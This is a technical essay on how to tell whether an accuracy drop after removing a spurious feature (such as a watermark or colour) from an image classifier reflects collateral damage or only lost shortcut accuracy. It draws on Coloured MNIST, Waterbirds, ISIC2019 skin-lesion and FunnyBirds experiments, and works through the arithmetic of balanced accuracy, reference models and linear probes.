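# Telling Collateral Damage from Lost Shortcut Accuracy When a Spurious Feature Is Removed from a Trained Model

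## How a shortcut raises test accuracy and why removing it lowers it

An image classifier, usually a neural network, learns to label pictures by training on many labelled pictures. Training favours any feature that predicts the label in those pictures, even if it is unrelated to what the label means. Suppose a network is trained to tell horses from cats, and most of the horse pictures but hardly any of the cat pictures have a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. The network can then get most horses right by finding the tag. It will look accurate until someone shows it a cat with a copyright tag, which it is liable to label as a horse. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) opens with this example.

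The tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of what the task is about. Ears, muzzle and mane are *core features*, which should determine the label. *Artifact* is a more exact word for a shortcut that is visibly present or absent in a picture, such as a watermark, a band-aid or a timestamp. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcuts". Other names are "spurious correlations" and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language. What counts as a shortcut depends on the question. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of landbird and waterbird pictures, where the background is irrelevant if the bird's own features should determine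 the label, but relevant if the habitat should.

The label and the tag divide the pictures into four *groups*: horses with a tag, horses without one, cats with a tag, and cats without one. The shortcut gives the right label for tagged horses and untagged cats, which are called *aligned* examples, and the wrong label for untagged horses and tagged cats, which are called *conflicting* examples. *Average group accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four, and *NeuronTune* (2025) describes it as a commonly used measure in this field.

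Engineers who find that a trained model relies on an artifact can try to remove the artifact's influence from the model itself, often without further training. Accuracy on the usual test set then often falls, for two possible reasons. The correction may have reduced the model's ability to use core features, which Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) call "collateral damage" in *Reactive Model Correction*. Or the model may only have lost its *shortcut-inflated accuracy*, the points it gained by using the shortcut. The accuracy figure alone can't distinguish the two. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that successful unlearning ought to decrease measured accuracy, "making it difficult to distinguish from simply confusing the network".

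### Projection and unit pruning

Inside a network, each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, the activations, and hands them to the next layer. *Projection* works on that list. The engineer first runs pictures with the artifact and pictures without it through the network up to some chosen layer, and looks for the direction that leads from the second set of activations to the first. Anders and colleagues found it by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets and taking its weight vector. Scaled to length one, this is the artifact direction v. The mean activation of the artifact-free pictures is z. From then on the activations a of every new picture pass through the formula

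h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

before they reach the remaining layers. The term vᵀ(a − z) is a single number, the distance by which this picture departs from the average clean picture along v. Multiplying that number by v turns it back into a list of activations, and the formula subtracts the result. With two activations, v = (1, 0), z = (1, 2) and a = (5, 3), the distance is 4 and the corrected activations are (1, 3). Every picture ends up with the same value along v, so the later layers can no longer separate tagged from untagged pictures by that direction, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Geometrically, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes it, the correction moves all data points onto one hyperplane perpendicular to the artifact direction.

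The method assumes that adding the artifact to a picture moves its activations along the direction v, and that all other concepts lie at right angles to v. Bareeva and colleagues state both assumptions and say that networks rarely meet them. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises horses by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the direction for stripes, so suppressing hurdles also weakens stripes, which distinguish zebras from horses.

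The size of such a loss depends on the angle between the core feature's direction and v. Suppose the core feature adds a vector u of length one to the activations, and the cosine between u and v is 0.6. The projection leaves u − 0.6v, so a later layer that reads the activations along u receives 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 of the former signal. If u and v were at right angles, nothing would be lost. The overlap also affects pictures that never contained the artifact, because clean pictures with different amounts of the core feature lie at different points along v, and the formula moves them all to the same point. A badly estimated v increases the damage. When Anders and colleagues put random directions into the formula as a check, accuracy on their toy data dropped considerably in every test.

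*Unit pruning* switches off single neurons instead of a direction. In the horse example one neuron may respond to the animal and another to the copyright tag, and the engineer keeps the first and silences the second. Linhardt and colleagues write the operation as a rescaling, aᵢ ← aᵢcᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and cᵢ a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 removes the neuron altogether. They needed a rule for cases in which nobody has yet noticed the artifact, so they computed the factors from a small set of clean pictures:

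cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

Here E[aᵢ²] is the neuron's mean squared activation on those pictures and λ sets the pruning strength. With λ = 1, a neuron with a mean square of 9 keeps 90% of its activation. A neuron with a mean square of 0.01 keeps about 1%, and its mean square is perhaps that low because it responds to tags and the clean pictures have none.

Pruning is a special case of projection. If v is the axis of one neuron and z is zero, the formula above sets that neuron to zero and changes nothing else. Pruning therefore has the same weakness as projection. Linhardt and colleagues note that one neuron may serve both valid and flawed strategies, so they also built a version that prunes combinations of neurons. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, also warns that removing shortcut components may discard useful knowledge.

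More recent work often prunes learned features instead of raw neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a test in which a classifier predicts, for example, a person's profession from such features, after training on data in which profession correlates with gender. The test consists of setting the features that encode gender to zero and measuring how well the classifier still predicts profession.

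Neither correction, in this basic form, retrains the model. The later layers receive activations that differ from those they were trained on, and their weights don't adjust to make more use of whatever core features remain.

### Why the usual test set shares the fault

The common way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of one dataset, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training pictures but not one that uses a shortcut, because the random draw takes pictures from all four groups in proportion to their numbers. If 95% of 10,000 pictures are aligned, a random test set of 2,000 will contain about 1,900 aligned ones, and chance will rarely move that share by more than a percentage point. The result is a *correlated test set*, in which the shortcut predicts the label about as well as it did in training.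 *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) likewise observes that performance on held-out data looks high when the test pictures come from the same process as the training pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of this. Their training images showed stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple network classified new images of the same kind very well, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fit the original data equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Testing on images drawn the same way cannot distinguish these rules.

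A larger sample does not help either, partly because of where the correlation comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduced. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and a larger sample will show this more clearly. A photographer's signature that occurs only on pictures of waterbirds is an accident of collection. A random split keeps both kinds of correlation in the test set. Breaking the link requires collecting, reweighting or editing pictures until the shortcut no longer predicts the label, which gives a *balanced test set*.

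Anders and colleagues trained a gender classifier on Adience, a dataset of face photographs in which shirt collars are common on men and rare on women. It reached 94.02% accuracy on the test set. When they projected out the collar direction at the tenth layer of the network's feature extractor, 3.1% of the women the model had misclassified became correct, and 0.9% of those it had classified correctly became wrong. For men, the figures were 8.4% and 0.4%. The projection fixed a larger share of the wrong predictions than it spoiled of the right ones, but overall accuracy still fell because the model had made far more right predictions than wrong ones.

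The team could not fully determine whether that fall in accuracy was collateral damage or the loss of a shortcut. As a separate check, they had added the collar direction to the activations of every picture and then projected it out again. The average probability for "female" was then 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the unmodified model. They reasoned that either the model had depended heavily on collars or the direction also contained other features that tend to accompany collars on men. Their heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that influence a decision, supported the second explanation, because uncovered ears had also lost influence. This doesn't settle the question, because the ears may themselves be a shortcut.

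### The same drop with three meanings

For a simple case one can calculate exactly how much room the headline figure leaves. Take a test set in which a share r of the examples is aligned. Assume symmetry: the model is equally accurate on both aligned groups, and equally accurate on both conflicting ones. Let a now stand for the accuracy on aligned examples (no longer for activations) and c for the accuracy on conflicting ones. Then

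test accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·c

Writing r as ½ + (r − ½), and 1 − r as ½ − (r − ½), turns this into

test accuracy = (a + c)/2 + (r − ½)(a − c)

The first term is the balanced accuracy, the score the model would reach if aligned and conflicting examples were equally frequent. In the symmetric case it equals the average group accuracy. (Balanced accuracy here averages over groups, not over classes as is usual in machine learning.) The second term is the accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting examples, multiplied by r − ½. On a balanced test set r is ½, so the second term is zero. Using the same test set before and after a correction keeps r fixed, so the change in test accuracy is the change in balanced accuracy plus (r − ½) times the change in the gap.

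Suppose r is 0.95 and a model has 98% accuracy on aligned examples and 60% on conflicting ones. Its balanced accuracy is 79% and its gap is 38 points, so its test accuracy is 79 + 0.45 × 38 = 96.1%. Three different corrections each lower its test accuracy to 89.8%.

| | Aligned | Conflicting | Test accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 98 | 60 | 96.1 | 79 | 38 |
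| Correction A | 90 | 86 | 89.8 | 88 | 4 |
| Correction B | 91 | 67 | 89.8 | 79 | 24 |
| Correction C | 92 | 48 | 89.8 | 70 | 44 |

The identity is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and the numbers are illustrative. Headline accuracy drops by 6.3 points in every row. Under A, balanced accuracy rises by 9 points, but the narrower gap subtracts 0.45 × 34 = 15.3 points. Under B, balanced accuracy doesn't change, and the whole drop comes from the gap. Under C, balanced accuracy falls by 9 points, but the wider gap adds back 2.7 points on the correlated test set, so the headline drop understates the harm.

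The same formula predicts each version's accuracy on other mixtures of examples. Correction A beats the original model when fewer than about 76% of the examples are aligned. B beats it only when most examples are conflicting. C is worse on every mixture because it is less accurate on both kinds of example. Someone who saw only the overall accuracies, 96.1 and 89.8, could not choose among the three.

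Real artifacts are rarely this symmetrical. A tag that appears on a fifth of the horse pictures and on no others is strong evidence of a horse when present, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. The four groups then have different sizes and accuracies. Test accuracy is still the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size, and it differs from the unweighted mean to the extent that the sizes are unequal. But the short formula in a and c no longer holds, so one has to report each group separately.

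Balanced accuracy is a better guide than overall test accuracy, but it can rise even when a correction does damage. Suppose that core features alone would support 92% accuracy on both kinds of example, a number that one could learn only from a *reference model*, trained where the shortcut is missing or uninformative. The shortcut in the original model then raises accuracy by 6 points on aligned examples and lowers it by 32 on conflicting ones. This asymmetry is natural because accuracy near the top of the scale can fall much further than it can rise. A flawless removal would bring both figures to 92%, raising balanced accuracy by 13 points and lowering test accuracy by 4.1. Correction A raised balanced accuracy by only 9 points. Its 90% on aligned examples is also below the 92% that core features could support, even though any remaining shortcut use helps on those examples. So A did some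 damage, which the large gain on conflicting examples hid. Correction B's unchanged balanced accuracy of 79% does not show that B was harmless either, because the gap narrowed by 14 points, which should by itself have raised balanced accuracy, and something offset that increase.

*Aligned Training* takes a higher score after pruning, measured on a balanced held-out set, as a sign that the unwanted attribute can be removed "without collateral damage to the target concept". A high score limits how large the damage can be, but it cannot rule out damage unless we also know what score the core features could have achieved.

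Worst-group accuracy is also incomplete, because it measures only one group out of four, and which group is worst can change. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) varied the strength of a correction on the MetaShift image dataset. Average accuracy and the accuracy in each class rose together up to a strength of roughly 0.01, so a mild correction need not improve one group at another's expense. Extremely strong corrections changed which group was worst and eventually corrupted the model. *BiasFlow* (2026) cautions that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that a network's inner layers have become insensitive to the shortcut.

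Researchers have tried several measurements that give more information than overall test accuracy. A reference model shows the accuracy that core features can reach by themselves. Accuracy on the *artifact-free subset*, the test pictures without the artifact, should hardly change if a projection leaves clean pictures alone, as it is assumed to do. Researchers can also add the artifact to test pictures of every class, which makes it useless as a clue to the label. Linhardt and colleagues did this when they compared test sets with the artifact in 0% and in 100% of the pictures. Measuring each group's accuracy before and after units are pruned shows where accuracy rose or fell. *Calibration*, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, can reveal a change in the model's confidence that accuracy does not measure.

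## Coloured digits: dividing a drop when the best honest score is known

The accuracy that core features alone can reach is usually unknown, but we can calculate it for Coloured MNIST, the dataset that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Coloured MNIST adds colour as a shortcut to MNIST's greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and the experimenter sets the shortcut's strength.

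Each picture first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. This label then flips with a probability of 25%, which gives the final label that the model has to predict. The picture is coloured red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, but the colour is wrong with a probability of 10% in one part of the training data, 20% in another and 90% in the test data. Most test pictures with label 1 are therefore green. Arjovsky and colleagues call the three parts environments. Because colour depends on the final label rather than the provisional one, it carries information that even a perfect reader of digits would lack.

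A quarter of the labels don't match the digit, so a model that recognises every digit is right 75% of the time in every environment. A model that uses only colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% on average if the two are the same size.

Using both digit and colour is no more accurate than using colour alone, which gives 85%. Suppose colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%. If a picture's colour points to label 1 and its digit points to label 0, the weight of label 1 is 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 and the weight of label 0 is 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Label 1 is nearly twice as likely, so the best guess follows the colour. The digit should affect the model's confidence but not its answer.

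Removing colour perfectly must therefore lower accuracy by ten points on data like the training data, from 85% to 75%, even if the model recognises digits without error before and after. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on aligned pictures and rises from 0% to 75% on conflicting ones. In the test environment, the same change raises accuracy from 10% to 75%.

### Dividing the drop

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks in three ways. They trained the ordinary model to minimise its errors on the training pictures, and the greyscale model to do the same on pictures without colour. For the invariant model they used the method that the paper introduces, which exploits the fact that colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, while the digit is equally reliable in both. The method adds a penalty whenever slightly rescaling the model's output would lower its error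 in either environment. A model that relies on the digit can avoid this penalty, but one that relies on colour can't, because the confidence that suits the 90% environment is too high for the 80% one.

The accuracies, in per cent, are means over ten runs:

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant model | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Greyscale model | 73.5 | 73.0 |
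| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

On the training environments, the invariant model is 16.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one. With the greyscale model as the reference, the drop splits in two:

87.4 − 70.8 = (87.4 − 73.5) + (73.5 − 70.8) = 13.9 + 2.7

The 13.9 points are the honest loss, which is accuracy the ordinary model got from the shortcut. The 2.7 points are a shortfall, since a network that never saw colour got them and the corrected network did not. Any collateral damage should appear in the shortfall.

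The honest loss is larger than the calculated ten points for two reasons. First, the ordinary model scored 87.4%, which is 2.4 points above the ceiling for any rule that works on new pictures, probably because the network memorised some of its training pictures, flipped labels included. That ceiling is 85%. Second, the greyscale model fell 1.5 points short of 75%. Testing on digits that the network has not trained on avoids the memorisation problem. *GRIT* (2025), for example, sets aside 10,000 digits before any colouring, then colours each of them at three different error rates.

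A held-out result in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) comes close to the ideal case. This version of the dataset contains only zeros and ones, and colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while the digit does so 75% of the time. The correction weighted the training pictures so that colour no longer predicted the label, and penalised any remaining dependence on colour. On held-out pictures with the training correlation, the ordinary model scored 90% and the corrected one 75%. Since 75% is the most a model can score without using colour, the entire 15-point drop was lost shortcut accuracy. When the researchers reversed the colours, the corrected model stayed at 75% and the ordinary one fell to 10%.

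A second correction in the same experiment, which used generated pictures instead of weights, scored 73% on the held-out pictures and 68% after the reversal, so its shortfall is 2 points on the first set and 7 on the second. The invariant model of Arjovsky and colleagues similarly fell short by 2.7 points in the training environments and 6.1 in the test environment. A corrected model that still uses colour a little gains accuracy wherever colour usually predicts the label correctly, which hides part of the shortfall.

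A balanced test set would remove that advantage. If the environments differed only in their colours, the invariant model's two scores would imply accuracies of about 71.6% on aligned pictures and 66.4% on conflicting ones, or 69% on balanced data. The greyscale model would score about 73%. The invariant model would then fall a little over four points short, and some of that gap may come from its remaining use of colour rather than from worse digit recognition.

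This correction happens during training, whereas projection and pruning change a finished model. The accuracy drop can be divided the same way for both kinds of method, because the calculation uses only three accuracies on the same test set.

### When the reference is a poor guide

A greyscale network's score is only an estimate of the ceiling, and it may be a poor one. On another version of Coloured MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a greyscale model that reached 82% with 500 training pictures and 93% with 2,000. A corrected model that scored 82% would look undamaged next to the first figure and 11 points short next to the second. To test whether a correction harmed a network trained on 500 pictures, researchers should use a reference that was also trained on 500, with the same architecture and as much tuning. To find the highest accuracy the digits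 allow, they need the best reference available.

A reference may also learn core features that work only where the shortcut is missing. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A network trained on birds against plain grey reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on grey pictures but only 75.2% on pictures with backgrounds. A network trained with backgrounds that did not predict the bird reached 91.9% on pictures with backgrounds. Presumably, training on plain grey had not taught the first network to separate a bird from a detailed background. Using that network as the reference for pictures with backgrounds could hide almost 17 points of damage.

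Leaving out a shortcut can also change which solution training reaches. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that this can increase error in a form of linear regression, even on balanced data.

Choosing a reference also requires judging which features are core. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) has a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour directly influences the label. A greyscale model discards that information, so its accuracy is too low to serve as the upper limit. The paper instead measures every method against the best accuracy attainable in each test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes cases in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is not. The natural reference in those cases is a network given only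 the colour.

For most real datasets, the main obstacle is the lack of data to train a reference. Deleting the colour from a digit is trivial, but cutting birds out of their backgrounds takes manual work. An easier option is to train only on examples without the artifact. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) does this with sentence pairs, some of which ended in two exclamation marks. It trains BERT, a language model, only on the pairs without the marks. This makes the training set smaller, which may leave the reference undertrained.

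They then applied several removal methods to this clean model. It had no shortcut accuracy to lose, so any drop in accuracy on test data without the correlation had to be damage. With methods other than the paper's own, the damage grew as the correlation in the data used for removal became stronger. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) explains how this can happen. A classifier trained to detect the unwanted concept will also use task features that correlate with it, so the direction it gives for projection mixes the concept with those features.

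### Damage, or features the model never learned

Suppose someone projects colour out of the ordinary network, and the edited network scores 61% on balanced pictures while the greyscale reference scores 73%. The 12-point gap could be damage from the projection, but it could also exist because the ordinary network never learned to read digits as well as the greyscale one did, since colour already let it get most training pictures right.

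This is likely to happen in Coloured MNIST. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, the digit contradicts the label in 25% of training pictures, while colour does so in only 10% or 20%. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that easier shortcuts slow the learning of core features, so a network that stops training early may lack features it would have learned later.

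The engineer can train a new linear classifier to check whether the original network had features that identify the digit. The engineer runs the uncorrected network on a set of balanced pictures, records the activations that enter its last layer, and fits a logistic regression to predict the label from them. The engineer then tests this classifier on other balanced pictures. Colour doesn't help predict the label in these pictures, so high accuracy means that the activations contain information about the digit that a linear classifier can use. If the accuracy is far below that of the reference, the original network did not provide that information in a linearly usable form.

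Fitting another such classifier to the corrected activations gives a finer division. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fresh classifier scores 70% on the original activations and 66% on the corrected ones. The 12 missing points then fall into three parts:

- 73 − 70 = 3 points that the original network never had available
- 70 − 66 = 4 points that the projection removed
- 66 − 61 = 5 points that are still available but that the old last layer does not use

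The four points are damage, but the five are harder to classify. The correction may have changed the activations so that the old weights no longer fit them, or the old last layer may have weighted the digit features badly from the start. Retraining the last layer would recover the five points in either case.

Kirichenko and colleagues used the fresh classifier on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and served as the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and was harder to recognise. It showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network used only the top half and scored 0% in its worst group. But a fresh classifier fitted to its activations could tell 7s from 9s with a worst-group accuracy of 99%. The network had scored 0% because its last layer did not use the information about the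 bottom half in those activations. The results were similar on a five-colour version of Coloured MNIST, where fresh classifiers came close to a reference model's accuracy even for networks whose worst-group accuracy had been 0%.

A fresh classifier can reach high accuracy even if the network did not learn the core feature from its training data. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted fresh classifiers on complete pictures. The classifiers reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. General-purpose detectors of strokes and edges are probably enough for the first two tasks. The 99% on 7s and 9s exceeds the control's 92.5%, so it is still good evidence of learning. For clothes and vehicles, the networks trained with perfectly agreeing halves did no better than the control. When the halves agreed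 in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, fresh classifiers beat the control on all three tasks and nearly matched the reference.

A network with low accuracy may still have learned part of a core feature. With very strong shortcuts, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that retraining the last layer did not recover all the core information. The network could still distinguish broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, with 96.83% accuracy, compared with 98.30% for a baseline model. It had mainly lost the finer distinctions.

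In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) extended the comparison to every depth of a network. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always does. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the shortcut was a handwritten digit blended into the upper-left corner. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean pictures and the others from skewed ones. They measured all error rates on clean test pictures.

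Consider a hybrid network whose early blocks learn from skewed pictures and whose later blocks learn from clean ones. If it makes more errors than a fully clean network, the early blocks are failing to pass on some core features, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call *core feature forgetting*. The fresh linear classifier is nearly the same test, except that only the last layer learns from clean data. The opposite hybrid has clean early blocks and skewed later ones. If it makes fewer errors than a fully skewed network, the skewed early blocks must have been making the shortcut easier to use, which the paper calls *spurious feature encoding*.

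One of their networks, a ResNet-18 pretrained on a large general image collection, had an error rate of 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after training on pictures in which a strong watermark matched the label 127 times out of 128. Keeping the earlier blocks from the skewed training but training the last layer on clean pictures removed about three quarters of the 21-point increase. The remaining five points or so are due to core information that the earlier blocks did not supply. The opposite hybrid, with clean blocks and a last layer trained on skewed pictures, made practically no additional errors, apparently because the clean blocks passed on too little about the watermark for the last layer to use.

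In general, the earlier blocks contributed most of the encoding and the last layers most of the forgetting, though the place of encoding varied. Networks encoded the watermark fairly early but encoded the shortcut late in face photographs where gender predicted hair colour. "Forgetting" here means a difference between two training runs, not a loss over time within one network. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not remove a shortcut from a finished model, so the five points estimate what would already be missing before a correction began.

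Their clean networks also show honest loss on photographs. When the watermark matched the label in every test picture, the clean ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.2% and the skewed one 0.3%. A correction that turned the skewed network into the clean one would lower accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on those pictures and raise it by 21 on clean ones.

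## Skin lesions and synthetic birds: testing on images without the artifact

When there is no data to train a reference model, a check that takes less work is to measure accuracy on the artifact-free subset, which projection should hardly change. Bareeva and colleagues did this with real skin images and computer-generated images of birds.

The skin images come from ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-ups of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. Three artifacts correlate with the diagnosis. Band-aids tend to appear next to ordinary moles, ink from skin markers next to moles and benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths), and lamp reflections next to benign keratoses. The team trained three common types of network (ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0) on these images.

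To find the direction for each artifact, they took 1,000 images without it, pasted a cut-out of the artifact onto each one, and compared the activations of the two versions at the last convolutional layer. They then projected out all three directions at once. If the directions are the columns of a matrix V, the projection formula becomes

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ accounts for overlap between the artifact directions, so that the formula doesn't subtract a shared part twice.

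The birds come from FunnyBirds, a program that assembles three-dimensional birds from interchangeable parts and places them in a scene with random background objects. Bareeva and colleagues generated ten classes with 1,000 birds each. Classes 0 to 3 differed only in the beak. Half the images of class 0 also contained the shortcut, which consisted of one to ten special objects, each at a fixed position relative to the bird. Every image had at least ten background objects, so the number of objects could not serve as a clue. Here the projection removed ten directions.

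The table shows each network before and after projection, in per cent. Macro F1 is a score that gives every class the same weight.

| | Accuracy, artifact-free images | Macro F1, artifact-free images | Accuracy, artifact images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 79.4 → 21.5 | 80.4 → 80.4 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 → 63.8 | 73.2 → 30.9 | 78.6 → 76.8 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 → 51.5 | 82.0 → 8.5 | 83.9 → 60.7 |
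| Birds, ResNet18 | 93.3 → 3.6 | 92.4 → 0.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 91.8 → 4.6 | 91.4 → 2.4 | 97.0 → 100 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 → 10.7 | 83.1 → 1.9 | 97.0 → 0.0 |

On the skin images, ResNet18's accuracy fell by 22.3 points where there was no artifact and stayed the same where there was one. A network that had only lost shortcut accuracy would have lost the most on images where the artifact was visible and pointed to the right class. The result on artifact images is less solid than it looks, because the published percentages fit a test set with only 56 of them, so each image accounts for 1.8 points. Macro F1 on those images rose from 33.4 to 40.2, so some predictions changed even though the number of correct ones stayed the same.

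### How much the shortcut could have contributed

An artifact-free image still contains shortcut information, because the artifact's absence is a clue to the class. Among the synthetic birds, a missing object makes class 0 about half as likely as it would otherwise be. A network that uses this clue gains some accuracy on artifact-free images and loses it when the correction works, so accuracy on these images can fall slightly even when the removal is flawless.

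We can calculate how large that fall could be for an ideal classifier. Take all test images with a certain appearance apart from the artifact. Let qᵢ be the number of them in class i, and sᵢ the share of those that contain the artifact. A classifier that ignores the artifact chooses the class i with the largest q. A classifier that notices its absence chooses the class j with the largest (1 − s)q, because these are the artifact-free images in each class. Its gain on artifact-free images is

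(1 − sⱼ)qⱼ − (1 − sᵢ)qᵢ ≤ (sᵢ − sⱼ)qᵢ ≤ sᵢqᵢ

The first step holds because qⱼ is no larger than qᵢ. The last term, sᵢqᵢ, is the number of artifact images in class i with this appearance. Summing over all appearances shows that the artifact's absence can't add more correct answers than there are images with the artifact.

The published bird percentages fit a test set of 66 artifact images and 934 artifact-free ones. Without the clue, an ideal classifier could therefore lose at most 66 correct answers out of 934, or about 7 percentage points. The three networks lost between 76 and 90 points. For the skin images, the limit is 56 answers, which would be about 6 points even if the test set had only 1,000 images. The networks lost between 16 and 34 points.

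Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured how much an artifact can inflate accuracy on the same skin dataset. They pasted the image of a microscope lens onto 10% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 points, and trained a VGG16 network at each level. They compared each network's accuracy, weighting all classes equally, on test images with the same share of pasted lenses and on test images without any. The lens raised accuracy by 0.2 points at the 10% level and 7.0 points at the 90% level. Melanoma is only one of the classes in that average, so accuracy on melanomas may have changed much more. Still, the 7.0-point gain was less than half the accuracy that each of the three skin networks lost to projection.

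### When a network gives the same answer to every image

Macro F1 shows what kind of damage this was. For each class, *recall* is the share of its images that the network labels correctly, and *precision* is the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. The class's F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro F1 averages these scores over all classes with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

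The classes in ISIC2019 are very uneven in size. Moles account for 12,875 of the 25,331 images, or 50.8%. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) lists 3,323 basal cell carcinomas and only 867 actinic keratoses. A program that always answers "mole" would therefore be about 51% accurate. For moles, its recall would be 100% and its precision 50.8%, giving an F1 score of 2 × 0.508 / 1.508 = 67.4%. The other seven classes would score zero, so the macro F1 would be 67.4% / 8 = 8.4%.

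After projection, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.5% and a macro F1 of 8.5 on the artifact-free test images. A model that labeled every image a mole would get these scores if 51.5% of those images showed moles. The same constant answer would also produce its scores on the artifact images, 60.7% accuracy and a macro F1 of 18.9, because 34 of those 56 images show moles and the set covers four classes. Bareeva and colleagues don't break the results down by class, but it is hard to see what else would produce all four numbers.

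The same calculation works for the birds. If ResNet18 assigned every bird to class 0, it would be right on the 34 artifact-free birds of that class and wrong on the other 900, which gives 3.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.7. EfficientNet-B0 seems to have assigned every bird to a single class other than 0. Doing so with a class of 100 birds gives 10.7% accuracy and a macro F1 of 1.9. The class can't be 0 because the artifact images all belong to class 0, and the model's accuracy on them is zero.

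A second bird experiment shows how a network that gives every image the same answer can look successfully corrected. In a two-class dataset, the team placed a green box in a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1. The trained ResNet18 classified 98.8% of the birds without a box correctly, but only 12.1% of the class 0 birds with one. Projection raised accuracy on class 0 birds with the box to 100%, but on birds without it, accuracy fell to 40.1% and macro F1 to 28.6, which is what the network would score by calling every bird class 0. Testing only on images with the box would have made the correction look perfect. After projection, VGG16 scored 59.9% without the box and 0% with it, which fits calling every bird class 1. EfficientNet-B0 still classified 91.6% of the birds without a box correctly, but projection did not reduce its dependence on the box.

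A network that always gives the same answer no longer uses core features. Its activations may still contain them if the projection only pushed every image across the same decision threshold. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the artifact directions and the directions that separate the classes. The point z may also have contributed, because the artifact-free birds they used to find the artifact directions all belonged to class 0. If z was the average of those birds, the projection gave every bird the position of an average class 0 bird along all ten directions. This would help explain why ResNet18 chose class 0, but not why EfficientNet-B0 chose another class.

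ResNet18 on the skin images is a less extreme case. Its accuracy of 61.0% is about ten points better than always giving the same answer, but its macro F1 of 21.5 is very low. If it still recognised every mole, and about 51.5% of the images were moles, then it recognised only about a fifth of all other lesions. We can't tell which ones from the two published scores. By rough arithmetic, a network that still finds half the melanomas could have these scores, and so could one that finds none. Recall for each class before and after projection would show which lesions the network stopped recognising, and a table of true against predicted classes would also show whether it now classifies the missed melanomas as moles.

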